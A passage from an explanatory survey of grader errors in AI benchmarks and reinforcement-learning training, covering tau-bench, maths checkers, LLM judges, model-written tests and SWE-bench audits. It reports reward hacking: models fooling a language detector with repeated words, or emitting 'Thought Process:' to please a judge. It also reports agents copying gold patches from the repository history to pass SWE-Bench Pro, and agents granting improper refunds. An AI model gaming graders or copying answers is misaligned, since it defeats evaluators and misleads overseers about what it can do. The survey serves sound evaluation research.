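The other reading is based on the rule's purpose. Airlines sell inflexible tickets cheaply so that people who value flexibility will pay more when they book. If passengers can wait until they need to change a ticket before buying the right to do so, fewer will pay for it in advance. The airline may have forgotten to rule out the combination. Staats and colleagues distinguish the true requirements from the document that records them, and here the agent complied with the document but may have violated a true requirement.

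A grader choosing between these readings would need to know whether the airline's staff may offer the upgrade for this purpose, and whether the policy permits everything it does not forbid or only what it lists. It would also have to read the conversation, since a database can record that a customer paid but not whether they understood the price. The first two questions have no answer outside the benchmark, because the airline exists only as a policy document and a set of records. The designers could settle them by adding a rule against the combination or by accepting a second final state.

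An expected refusal is also harder to verify than most references. It is correct only if no sequence of permitted actions would give the customer what they want, so finding a single sequence that does proves it wrong. To rule that out, the designers would have to search the policy for such sequences as thoroughly as the agents do.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) drew up a checklist for agentic benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones, including τ-bench, SWE-bench Verified and BIRD. Seven of the ten had flaws in what they call outcome validity, meaning that the grader passes a result if and only if the agent succeeded. Such flaws include both accepting failed results and rejecting successful ones, and the total does not show which was more common.

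Most of the errors that they measured were wrongful acceptances:

| Benchmark | Flaw in the grader | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Passes an agent that does nothing when the right response is a refusal | Up to 38 points too high |
| KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips | Tries too few kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena, which tests web browsing | Ignores irrelevant text and accepts some empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
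| OSWorld, browser tasks | Looks for page elements that websites have since changed | 28 points too low |

Of these benchmarks, only OSWorld marked correct results as failures, and it did so because a reference was outdated. Website changes had broken 13 of its 46 browser tasks, or 28%. The agent would lose the full 28 points only if it would otherwise have passed all 13.

The imbalance may partly reflect that wrongful acceptance is easier to demonstrate. An agent that returns nothing will expose it, while demonstrating wrongful rejection requires a correct result that the designers did not foresee. Zhu and colleagues checked whether τ-bench's reference includes every state that success can produce, and gave it full marks because they considered the successful database state unique. The customer with several credit cards shows that more than one state can be correct.

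The agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. In the simplified upgrade case, a reference that requires an unchanged database would wrongly pass an agent that never answers the customer and wrongly fail one that finds a permitted way to help.

### Twenty-five flawed airline tasks

The final database doesn't show why an agent failed. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (May 2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues looked for explanations in the logs of 13 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. These logs record everything an agent read, wrote and did.

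Their measure of reliability, pass^5, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of five attempts at the same task. If an agent makes nᵢ attempts at task i and cᵢ of them succeed, the estimate over T tasks is

pass^5 = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)

where C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from n. Suppose an agent succeeds on nine attempts out of ten. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 126 of them leave out the failure, so the task contributes 126/252 = 0.5. A grader that wrongly fails an agent only now and then can therefore do a lot of damage to its reliability score.

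The models' average pass^5 was 20.8% across all 50 tasks. Kirgis and colleagues judged 25 of those tasks flawed, and the average on the other 25 was 40.0%. The first figure is 48% lower than the second, so they describe reliability as understated by nearly 50%.

Because the two halves are the same size, the average on the removed tasks must have been about 1.6%. The search was likely to find such low-scoring tasks because it began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. Two language models then reviewed failed runs, and the researchers checked each task by hand. Removing low-scoring tasks raises an average whether the tasks are flawed or just hard, so the result depends on those manual checks. The review rules excluded runs that had passed, so the review could not find wrong solutions that had been accepted. The models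 might not score 40.0% if somebody repaired all 50 tasks, since the flawed ones could turn out easier or harder than the rest.

Kirgis and colleagues sorted the flaws into nine policy inconsistencies, eight ambiguous instructions and eight database or grading errors. Their short descriptions of the tasks allow a finer division:

| Cause | Tasks | Does the grader reject a correct result? |
|---|---|---|
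| The reference actions break the written policy | 9 | Yes, because the reference is wrong |
| The request has more than one reasonable reading | 5 | Yes, if the agent chooses another valid reading |
| The simulated customer departs from its instructions | 3 | Depends on whether the agent should serve the customer it met or the one the designers planned |
| The grader mishandles a type of data | 2 | Yes |
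| A record or tool is faulty | 6 | Sometimes, but the right result may be out of reach |

In several of the nine policy cases, the reference solution includes cancelling a booking that the policy forbids the agent to cancel, so an agent that follows the policy fails. One of the faulty tools is meant to upgrade cabins but changes only the price. An agent cannot complete an upgrade with it, so there is no correct result for the grader to reject.

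By this count, only about five of the 25 tasks have a single reference that excludes a valid alternative. Accepting more final states would help with those, but the policy cases need a corrected reference and the faulty tool needs to be repaired.

Auditors did not fully agree on which tasks were flawed. The *SABER* team at Amazon had already flagged 24 airline tasks, which Kirgis and colleagues learned only after finishing their own analysis. The two lists share 20 tasks, and nine tasks appear on only one. Language models flagged more: GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, of which the researchers agreed with 23 and 24. Removing every task that one of these models flagged would have discarded about ten that people considered sound.

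*SABER* corrected flawed tasks and clarified policies instead of removing the tasks, so the benchmark kept its full coverage. Removing tasks is quicker but changes what the benchmark measures. In 13 of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues kept, the customer is told to press for something the policy forbids. They used those tasks to measure how often agents gave in. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. A grader that accepted any outcome that satisfied the customer would pass both the airline loophole and these breaches.

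## 2025–2026: graders that train models, and graders that models write

Developers use graders to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts a problem several times and a grader gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that earned a 1. The grader is usually a program that compares a mathematical answer with a reference, or a test suite that runs generated code.

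The error rates r and a determine how much a reward tells the model. Let C be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one. A correct attempt earns the reward with probability 1 − r and a wrong one earns it with probability a, so

expected reward = a + (1 − a − r)C

A correct attempt (C = 1) earns 1 − r on average, and a wrong one (C = 0) earns a. The difference, J = 1 − a − r, is also the divisor in the correction for benchmark scores. With the earlier illustrative rates of r = 0.20 and a = 0.05, a correct attempt earns 0.80 on average, a wrong one earns 0.05, and J is 0.75.

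A common training method called GRPO compares each attempt with the average for the same problem. If a share p of the attempts is correct, the average reward is a + Jp. A correct attempt is then J(1 − p) above the average and a wrong one is Jp below it. The constant a has cancelled out, and the grader's errors have multiplied every difference by J. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the signal but not its direction.)

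Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means over a whole training run. If J is positive, the model gradually stops giving wrong answers. If J is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and if it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. Random grading errors should therefore mostly slow training down. In experiments on programming problems with artificial grading errors, they found the predicted boundary at J = 0.

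Some models tolerate random errors much better than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, even though J was higher, at 0.4.

### Errors that depend on how an answer looks

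The formula assumes that the grader is equally likely to reject any correct answer, which is often untrue of a grader built around a reference. Suppose r is 0.05 for correct answers in the reference's style and 0.25 for other correct answers, while a is 0.05 throughout. The expected reward is then 0.95 for a correct answer in the reference's style, 0.75 for any other correct answer, and 0.05 for a wrong answer. Training still favours correct answers, but it also unintentionally favours the reference's style by 0.20. If the grader rejects every answer in some style, a correct answer in that style earns 0, less than the 0.05 that a wrong answer earns on average.

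In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always grade correctly. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, using graders with deliberately introduced errors. With an accurate grader, both models improved from about 20% to 90% accuracy.

One grader rejected every answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to reply in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repeated words that fooled the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. The final accuracy would not show that the grader had changed how the models write. Gupta and Joshi mention a milder case outside the laboratory, where models learned to put their answers in a LaTeX box because a widely used checker looked for one.

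A model can't always learn to avoid wrongful rejection. If a grader rejects every answer in a subject, all attempts at a problem get the same reward. None scores above or below the average, so the model learns nothing from those problems.

Wrongful acceptance did more damage in these experiments. Egashira and colleagues built one grader that accepted any response containing "Certainly", and accuracy stopped improving at about 64%. When they used a grader that accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell to almost zero because the model began writing Python code and making up its output. The result depended on how often the trigger word appeared at the start of training and whether responses containing it tended to be right. A grader's average error rate before training is therefore a poor guide to how it will affect the model.

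### Checkers of mathematical answers

Even in mathematics, where most problems have one answer, an RLVR checker can reject a correct answer because it is written differently from the reference, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on a strong reasoning model's answers. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder set of problems. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and its judgments closely matched people's on a sample of 1,000.

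The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models. Stronger models solve more of the problems whose answers are long or have many equivalent forms. A strict checker may therefore become less accurate as the model it is training improves.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, used metamorphic testing to measure how checkers wrongly reject answers, without needing anyone to judge the answers. The method rewrites a reference answer in a way that cannot change its meaning, then runs the checker on the two versions, so any rejection must be a mistake. Xin tried 43 kinds of rewriting on 4,990 answers and scored each checker only on the forms it was designed to handle.

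The four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Two of them were Math-Verify with different settings, and they disagreed on about half of the pairs. With the default settings, 93% of Math-Verify's failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Real models don't add stray punctuation as often as Xin's rewrites did, so these figures are not estimates of r in training. But they show that a reported score can depend heavily on a setting that papers rarely mention.

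One checker in the test also accepted wrong answers, because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. This kind of tolerance suits measured quantities but not problems that ask for an exact count.

Correcting wrongful rejections improves training slightly. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B first with a rule-based checker alone, then with a small language model added to recheck answers the rules rejected. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took about a quarter longer. *TinyV* uses the same arrangement, and Gupta and Joshi put its gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points. They note that nobody reported how often its model accepts wrong answers.

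That omission matters because a model in training can find and exploit such mistakes. When Huang and colleagues trained their small checker further, it judged a fixed set of answers more accurately, but the model it was grading learned to fool it and reached only 55.6%. Gupta and Joshi describe a more extreme case, in which a judge tended to approve responses that opened as if they were about to reason. By the end of training, 94% of the model's responses consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

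Errors that a model cannot easily exploit do less harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming exercises whose tests were too weak. On average, training did not increase the share of faulty programs that passed. Close to half of the reward that looked undeserved went to programs with real bugs. The rest apparently went to programs wrongly rejected by the stricter tests used to measure the errors, so those tests overstated how often the weak ones accepted faulty programs.

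### Answer keys and tests written by models

Training needs far more graders than people can write, so developers increasingly ask language models to write the answer keys and tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can do this in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* by comparing two abilities. In judging, the model sees one candidate and decides whether it is acceptable. In authoring, it writes a key or test suite that should accept every acceptable candidate and nothing else.

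They avoided using a model to mark the results by choosing four kinds of task with an independent source of truth:

- The model sees 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and lists the words that fit.
- It does the same with a list of whole numbers and a rule such as "divisible by 3".
- It reads a definition and lists every single word with that meaning. The reference is WordNet, a dictionary database that groups synonyms.
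- It reads the description of a Python function and writes tests for it. The tests then grade 1,560 correct and 904 incorrect programs, sorted using HumanEval+, the expanded version of HumanEval.

The first two tasks have complete answers that a program can compute. WordNet leaves out some real synonyms, so a model that lists one of them loses marks unfairly. HumanEval+ can also misgrade a program, though much less often than the original tests.

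The scores below are F1 scores for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model in the main group. F1 here combines precision, the share of accepted candidates that are acceptable, with recall, the share of acceptable candidates that are accepted.

| Task | Judging | Authoring |
|---|---|---|
| Words that fit a rule | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Numbers that fit a rule | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Synonyms | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Tests for Python functions | 0.90 | 0.59 |

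Judging a supplied candidate is easier than writing the whole set of valid answers, which requires producing every member and deciding when the list is complete. To check whether the models had simply failed to understand the rules, Chen and colleagues asked them to write each rule as a short program instead of listing the words. Even the smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 0.999 this way, compared with 0.26 when it listed the words itself.

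These results come from models that answered immediately. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, its gap between judging and authoring on the word lists shrank from 0.26 to 0.01, presumably because it could apply the rule to each word in turn. Reasoning helped less consistently with writing tests. On 80 Python problems, Claude Opus 4.8's tests accepted 49% of correct programs without reasoning and 79% with it. GPT-5.1's tests accepted 39% without reasoning and 32% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

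Without reasoning, the four main models wrote tests that accepted only 19–42% of the correct programs and rejected 94–98% of the incorrect ones. For Qwen2.5-72B, r is 0.58 and a is 0.03, so J is about 0.39. Rad and colleagues' result implies that training with such tests would be slow but successful, but the errors are concentrated in particular suites. A suite that rejects every correct program for a problem gives the model no useful signal on that problem, however many attempts it makes.

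Chen and colleagues attribute the rejections partly to requirements that the models invented, but their breakdown of 164 test suites written by Qwen2.5-14B suggests that mistakes in working out the expected output were more common. Only 34 suites accepted the reference program. Of the other 130, 15 crashed and 115 ran properly but checked for behavior the reference did not have. When they replaced each wrong expected output with the reference's actual output, about 79 of the 130 suites accepted the reference. The remaining suites all contained an invented requirement that the function raise an error on inputs the description never mentioned.

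These two mistakes need different remedies. Running a correct reference program exposes a wrong sum, but it may miss an invented requirement that the program happens to meet.

### Why missing answers are hard to notice

Chen and colleagues tested whether a second reader would catch an author's mistakes. They took correct synonym lists, either added two wrong words or removed two right ones, and asked a model to repair each list.

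| Reviewer | Wrong words found | Missing words found |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% |

The largest model found more of the missing words mainly because it suggested many more words. Even when a list was already complete according to WordNet, the largest model proposed 5.5 additions on average, compared with about one for the smaller models.

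The difference arises because a reviewer sees only the answers already in the key. Someone reading a list of words for "big" can easily object to "purple", but has to think of "sizeable" unprompted to notice that it is missing. Even someone who could judge every word perfectly could not be sure the list was complete without checking all the words outside it. A review that only removes entries makes a key stricter and never restores a valid answer.

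Synonyms are a hard case because people disagree about what a word can mean. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the word lists with GPT-5.1 as the reviewer, showing it all 15 candidates. It found 94% of the wrong entries and 64% of the missing ones, but it also proposed many changes to lists that were already correct. Subtracting those false alarms leaves 30 percentage points for wrong entries and 9 for missing ones, and the second figure could be zero. They did not run this test on code, so it is less certain that reviewers of test suites have the same weakness.

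### What a flawed key costs in training

To measure the effect of the answer key, Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed only in the key used to grade them. One key came from Qwen2.5-14B and the other was the reference. They ran each comparison six times.

In the first experiment, the model had to name a whole number that satisfied a rule, such as being between 20 and 80 and divisible by 3 or 5. The generated key contained 93% of the right answers. Models trained on it reached 95.3% accuracy on new rules, compared with 97.2% for those trained on the complete key, a difference of 1.9 points. The models trained on the generated key did worse in all six pairs, by 0.1 to 3.2 points.

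In the second experiment, models had to give a word that matched a definition. The generated key contained only 51% of WordNet's answers. Models trained on this key gave a word from WordNet's list 72.6% of the time, compared with 91.1% for models trained on WordNet. The 18.5-point difference overstates the loss of accuracy if some of the words outside WordNet's list were good synonyms. The models trained on WordNet also had the advantage of being scored against the list they trained on.

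Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and argue that the gap would remain after plausible corrections, but it almost disappears in one of their own examples. If 70% of the unlisted words were good synonyms in the first group and 10% in the second, true accuracy would be 0.726 + 0.274 × 0.7 = 0.918 in the first group and 0.911 + 0.089 × 0.1 = 0.920 in the second. Nobody checked the unlisted words by hand, so the 1.9-point result is the more reliable one.

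Neither figure measures the effect of missing answers alone, because the generated keys also contained wrong answers. In the synonym experiment, 18% of the answers that earned a reward after training were not in WordNet, compared with 4% under the reference key. Generated test suites may harm training more than either key, since they reject far more correct answers, but these experiments did not include training on them.

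### Checking a grader with one correct solution

Chen and colleagues propose a simple safeguard, which is to run each generated suite on a solution already known to be correct and discard the suite if it rejects that solution. On HumanEval+, this cut wrongful rejection from 58–92% to at most about 5%, but only 5–39% of the suites survived. (The paper's detailed results go slightly higher than its summary, to 95% for the weakest author before the check.)

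| Author of the tests | Wrongful rejection before | Wrongful rejection after | Suites that survive | Wrong programs that survivors reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 58% | 1% | 39% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81% | 5% | 20% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0% | 13% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 0% | 5% | 54% |

The check works because most suites were either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. But it also passes suites that accept any program, as a quarter of Mistral's few surviving suites did. Discarding most of the suites probably also leaves the easier problems, since a model is most likely to write correct tests for those.

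Repairing the expected outputs, as in the breakdown above, makes many of the discarded suites usable. For Qwen2.5-14B, the usable share rose from 21% to 69%. The repaired suites wrongly rejected 3.6% of correct programs and still caught about 95% of the wrong ones, so the model had chosen useful inputs even when it got the outputs wrong. But the repair treats whatever the reference returns as the required output, so a repaired test will reject any other output the description permits.

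A single correct solution can reveal an overly strict requirement only by failing to meet it, so the exact-match test from the three-job example would pass this check. Chen and colleagues had measured wrongful rejection using only solutions from Qwen models, so Qwen's tests had been run on programs written much like its own. To look for overly strict requirements that the Qwen solutions had missed, they collected another 1,781 correct solutions from three other model families and ran the tests again.

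For the Qwen2.5-14B suites that had passed the check, the wrongful rejection rate rose from 1.0% to 6.4%. Among repaired suites, it rose from 3.5% to 12.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 5.9% to 16.1% for Mistral 7B. These rates are still far below those of unchecked suites, but the increases show that some tests had enforced incidental features of one family's solutions.

Even the new solutions counted as correct only if they passed HumanEval+'s tests, so both groups excluded any valid program that those tests reject. HumanEval's problems are short functions that mostly allow one output, so a check that works there may miss more in a large software project. SWE-bench's tests, including the scikit-learn test that requires a particular warning, all pass the same check because they accept the gold patch.

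Additional correct solutions would help if they were different enough. They are hardest to find for a new task, where the developer may not have even one.

### Models as judges of code

If models judge programs better than they write tests, a developer could skip the tests and ask a model whether each program is correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tried this with five models on more than 700 short programming tasks. Each task had one correct and one faulty program, and the models saw the task description but no tests.

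The rates depended heavily on whether they asked for a verdict alone or also for an explanation and a fix. The table gives the rates for both on HumanEval.

| Judge | Correct programs rejected, verdict only | Correct programs rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 84% |

GPT-4o accepted 2.4% of the faulty programs when it gave only a verdict and none when it also had to explain and repair them. Asking a reviewer to fix a program may suggest that something is wrong with it. But the effect was not universal. Asking Mistral Small for an explanation but not a repair made it reject fewer correct HumanEval programs.

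Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for wrongful rejections by their main complaint. In 14.1% of them, the model had added a requirement that was not in the description. In 48.2%, the complaint was faulty logic, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. In 13.2%, it was a boundary mistake, such as confusing "less than" with "at most", and in 11.7%, the model had misread the description. Invented requirements are therefore a problem when models judge code, but a clearer specification would not prevent most of these errors.

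To correct this, they ran the judge's proposed fix alongside the original program and overruled the rejection if both passed the tests or only the original did. The average rate of wrongful rejection on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3%, while acceptance of faulty programs usually rose by a percentage point or two. But this method relies on the benchmark's own tests, and a developer with good tests has little need for the judge.

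An earlier study, *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), found that LLM judges both rejected correct code and accepted wrong code. It tested eight models as judges of Java and Python functions. The best, GPT-4-turbo, which is now an old model, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions and 50% of the wrong ones (J = 0.22). For Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones (J = 0.11).

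Some of GPT-4-turbo's verdicts also depended on details that don't affect what a program does. Crupi and colleagues took correct functions that the model had accepted and rewrote them without changing their behaviour, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. The model then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones.

It also rejected correct code more often when people had written it. It rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which were correct, compared with 28% of all correct Java functions. It may favor code that looks like a model's own work. But the correct functions written by models probably came from easier problems, which would also make them easier to judge. A similar difference may help explain why the Qwen models did well in Chen and colleagues' experiment, where they judged programs from their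 own family, while Jin and Chen's judges so often rejected the benchmarks' own reference programs.

The case for judges is strongest where tests are poor or impossible to write. Before their experiment, Crupi and colleagues checked the tests that came with 230 Java problems and found that 20 of the reference solutions failed. An empty function passed the tests for another nine problems, and a function that only returned a fixed value passed for 17 more. A judge that reads the code might notice that a function is empty.

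No test suite can decide whether a written summary of a program is good. GPT-4-turbo's ratings of how fully a summary described the code agreed with people's ratings at 0.58 for Java and 0.63 for Python, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. People agreed with one another at 0.81 and 0.69. A model with that level of agreement can rate thousands of summaries that nobody would have time to read, though GPT-4-turbo agreed less well with people on whether a summary was concise.

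Combining several judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their votes were worth about two independent ones. Knight and Leveson found the same weakness in independently written programs.

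## 2026: audits of the SWE-bench benchmarks

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped rising. The best published result went from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear how many of the remaining failures were due to model errors. Over the rest of the year, several groups audited Verified and the benchmarks meant to replace it. They disagreed on whether scores were too low or too high, partly because some looked mainly at failed attempts and others at passing ones.

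### February: the tasks that o3 often failed

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks, out of 500, that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these 138 tasks.

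| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests for functions the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

One of the overly strict tests comes from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The issue asks Pylint's diagram tool to show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The hidden tests start with this line:

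`from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node`

The human developer created `get_annotation` as part of the fix, and the issue never mentions it. A model could put the same logic in an existing function and produce correct diagrams, but importing `get_annotation` would fail and Python would stop before running any test in the file. SWE-bench's original filter should have removed a task that produces this import error, and the 2024 reviewers should have noticed the problem.

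A SymPy task has the second kind of fault. SymPy's developers fixed three issues in one pull request, so the tests cover all three, but the task description includes only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the true share may be higher because the engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Models were passing some of the 82, so the flaws did not limit scores to 83.6%, the highest possible score if no model could pass any of them. That limit would have been only 2.7 points above the best result at the time and could have explained why progress had slowed.

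### How memorised fixes get past strict tests

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not specify. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so a model's training data may include the fix or release notes describing it.

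To look for more cases, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 had access to the gold patch, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of it. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced gold patches or exact wording from some task descriptions. Gemini reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many tasks each model had memorized.

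Remembering a fix lowers a model's rate of wrongful rejection, r. On the Pylint task, r is close to 1 for a model that works out its own solution and close to 0 for one that remembers the name `get_annotation`. Two models that are equally good at programming could differ by 6.2 points on Verified if only one of them remembered the details needed for those 31 tasks. Tests that accept any correct fix would reduce this advantage, because a model that can already solve the problem would gain nothing by remembering someone else's solution.

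OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro. Scale AI maintains this benchmark, which applies the SWE-bench method to larger changes and has 731 public tasks from 11 projects.

### March: would the maintainers merge it?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared Verified's tests with the judgement of the software's maintainers. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 tasks, and decided whether they would merge each change or ask for further work. METR also gave them 47 of the original gold patches and did not tell them who had written which change.

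The maintainers accepted only 68% of the gold patches, although their projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If 60% of a model's changes pass the tests and maintainers would merge 25%, the adjusted merge rate is 25/0.68 = 37%, which narrows the gap from 35 points to 23. Across the five models, the adjustment reduced the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2.

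This adjustment applies the earlier correction for grading errors with r = 0.32 and a = 0, which assumes that the maintainers reject 32% of good changes and never accept a bad one. It also assumes that they are equally strict with people and models, which may not be true. METR acknowledges that the maintainers may have recognised some of the gold patches.

The 24.2-point gap doesn't measure how often the tests accept wrong code, because maintainers rejected some changes for bugs and others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, neither of which Verified tries to test. But METR found a similar gap when it counted any change that was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, so minor objections probably don't explain most of it. The models also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review.

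For its main result, METR assumed that maintainers would reject everything the tests had rejected. It checked this on 31 failed changes covering 27 issues and found a wrongful rejection on only one issue. That looks hard to reconcile with OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks, but there are several reasons not to read too much into it:

- METR did not choose the 31 changes at random. Even if it had, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%.
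- Maintainers who turn down a third of gold patches will also turn down some correct changes that failed the tests, so the check misses some wrongful rejections.
- OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct fix, while METR counted failed changes that were fit to merge. A model can write a bad fix for a task that also has a bad test.

### May: Datacurve compares two benchmarks

In late May, the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks in five programming languages. Datacurve builds training data for coding models, according to AI Engineer (2026), so it stands to gain from showing that existing benchmarks are poor. It wrote the tasks from scratch instead of taking them from GitHub. Epoch AI, a research group, describes the tests as hand-written programs that check what a solution does rather than how it does it.

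Datacurve also audited both benchmarks. It drew 30 tasks at random from each and ran ten model configurations three times on every task, giving 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each attempt had solved the problem. VentureBeat reports how often the test results differed from the model's judgments.

| Benchmark | Rejected correct solutions | Accepted wrong solutions |
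|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 24% | 8.5% |
| DeepSWE | 1.1% | 0.3% |

The Pylint problem also occurred in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. In one Pro task, the gold patch reorganised a private helper function. An agent solved the problem by writing the same logic directly where the program needed it, but it failed because the tests tried to import a name that existed only in the gold patch.

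It isn't clear what the percentages are shares of. VentureBeat writes that Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time, which suggests a share of correct solutions. But it also says the tests were wrong on about a third of all attempts, a figure it apparently got by adding 24% and 8.5%. Adding them is valid only if both are shares of all attempts.

If the tests reject 24% of correct attempts (r) and accept 8.5% of incorrect ones (a), the overall error rate is 0.24p + 0.085(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that are correct. This is about 16% when half of the attempts are correct, and it cannot exceed 24%. If both figures are instead shares of all attempts, and half of the attempts passed, then 50 − 8.5 + 24 = 65.5 of every 100 attempts were correct. The tests would have rejected 24 of those 65.5, so r would be 37%.

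The figures depend on a language model that may have missed bugs. If it judged a faulty program correct, Datacurve would have counted the tests' rejection as a mistake. The 900 attempts are also less informative than 900 independent ones would be, because a strict test tends to reject many attempts at the same task. In the extreme case where errors depend only on the task, the effective sample is the 30 tasks. The standard error of the 24% is then √(0.24 × 0.76 / 30), or about 8 points, and the 95% margin is about 15 points either way. The difference from DeepSWE is too large for sampling error to explain, but the same model judged the attempts on both benchmarks.

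The audit also found that some agents were copying the answer. Pro's test environments contained each project's full history, including the gold patch. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 looked up the patch in more than 12% of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed, which accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never did so. Like memorisation, copying gets an agent past an overly strict test, because the copied patch contains every name the test requires.

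The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in mid-June because of this copying. The change raised the score of GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which scored 73.

In *Auditing DeepSWE*, Kim (2026) ran all of the DeepSWE benchmark's 113 reference solutions through their own tests. All of them failed at first because of a mistake in Kim's setup, and four still failed after Kim corrected it. Kim could not tell whether the tasks were broken, the tests were unreliable or the surrounding software had changed. A random sample of 30 tasks has a 29% chance of missing all four, so Datacurve's low error rates do not rule out such failures.

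In *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Datacurve reports that in its June revision it removed unreliable tests, stopped changes in outside software from affecting the results, and began grading each patch in a separate environment. Most scores moved by only a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37%.

### July: OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

OpenAI next audited SWE-Bench Pro, as described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter examined the task descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and classed 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark.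 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

It sorted the faults into four categories:

- **Overly strict tests** require details of the implementation that the description never states.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model could not reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
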